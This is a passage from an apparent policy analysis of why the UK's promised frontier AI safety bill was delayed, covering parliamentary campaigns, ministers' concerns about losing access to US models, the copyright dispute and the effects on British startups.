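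In Parliament the campaign grew through 2025 and 2026. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants a pause in frontier AI development, coordinated a letter about the companies' safety commitments that more than 60 politicians signed. It also helped organise a debate in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead another debate in November 2026. Davies (2026) calls it the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, presumably because it would be in the main chamber.

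Some campaigners wanted far more than Labour had promised. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A minister could consistently oppose the bill and still favour Labour's pledge, because banning a future kind of AI is very different from testing the models companies sell now.

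The public seems to agree with the campaigners. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe systems. Pollsters seldom ask what people would give up for such measures, which is the question Reynolds raised.

On 6 December 2026 Reynolds told the BBC that the problem would be if Britain legislated and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent testing before release and said no country could pass such a law alone. He thought proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go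 away*, quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. Compulsory testing had been central to Kyle's plan, so Reynolds was rejecting Labour's own earlier idea as well as the campaigners' additions. In the same week Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

AISI examines some models before companies release them to businesses and the public. Officials feared that AISI could lose this early access if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Narayan's October statement makes that fear credible, because he said ministers had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government to keep the arrangement going.

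But the same episode also supports the case for binding rules. If Britain has to renegotiate access when powerful new models appear, it could lose that access even if it passes no law, and the business committee's MPs had already warned that voluntary cooperation guaranteed nothing. A statutory duty would make testing a condition of selling in Britain. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, made a similar argument in reply to Reynolds, saying Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

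Whether a lab would accept those terms depends on how much it values British customers and how much it fears other countries copying the rule. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangers, and American labs still sell there, which suggests Reynolds was too pessimistic. But the EU is a much larger market, so a lab might accept demands there that it would refuse in Britain.

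### Which explanations hold up

Concern about America is the best-supported reason for the delay. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that the government was worried about losing American investment. Nearly two years later a cabinet minister raised a similar concern on television, but by then the worry was about losing access to American AI models. This concern cannot explain why ministers had no bill ready in July 2024, when Biden was still in office. The likelier reason for that is that Labour had promised a law before working out what it should contain.

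Ministers chose to let the copyright dispute delay the bill by about a year, when they could have passed Kyle's narrow bill first and argued about copyright afterwards. Growth policy helps to explain which bills got parliamentary time in May 2026, but a government can want faster trials for startups without opposing duties on large labs. The changes of minister must have added some months to the delay, but Kyle's original plan had only two parts, and any successor who wanted it could have revived it quickly.

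### What the delay meant for startups

The delay helped startups less than one might expect, because the bill would have bound few of them directly. Labs can also still pass on the effects of the laws in California, New York and the EU to startups through their contracts.

Uncertainty did more harm, mainly over copyright. A startup that wants to train its own model in Britain cannot be sure what material it may lawfully use. The picture agency Getty Images raised the question in court when it sued Stability AI, but it dropped its training claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that he knew of no leading case on the subject. When ministers tied copyright to the safety bill in 2025, they left startups that wanted to train their own models waiting for an answer that had little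 to do with frontier safety. Startups that only rent somebody else's model had less reason to mind the wait.

Reynolds's argument matters most to those startups. If a lab withdrew from Britain rather than submit to a test, a company whose product used its model would have to rebuild the product on another, perhaps worse, model. A company running an open model on its own machines could carry on. Neither Hallas nor the Coalition has a known position on whether the risk of losing models outweighs the case for compulsory tests.

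Delaying the bill is risky for startups too. The MPs on the business committee argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and small, little-known firms depend on that trust more than Google does. A serious accident could also push Parliament into legislating within weeks, leaving little time to argue over who counts as a "developer".
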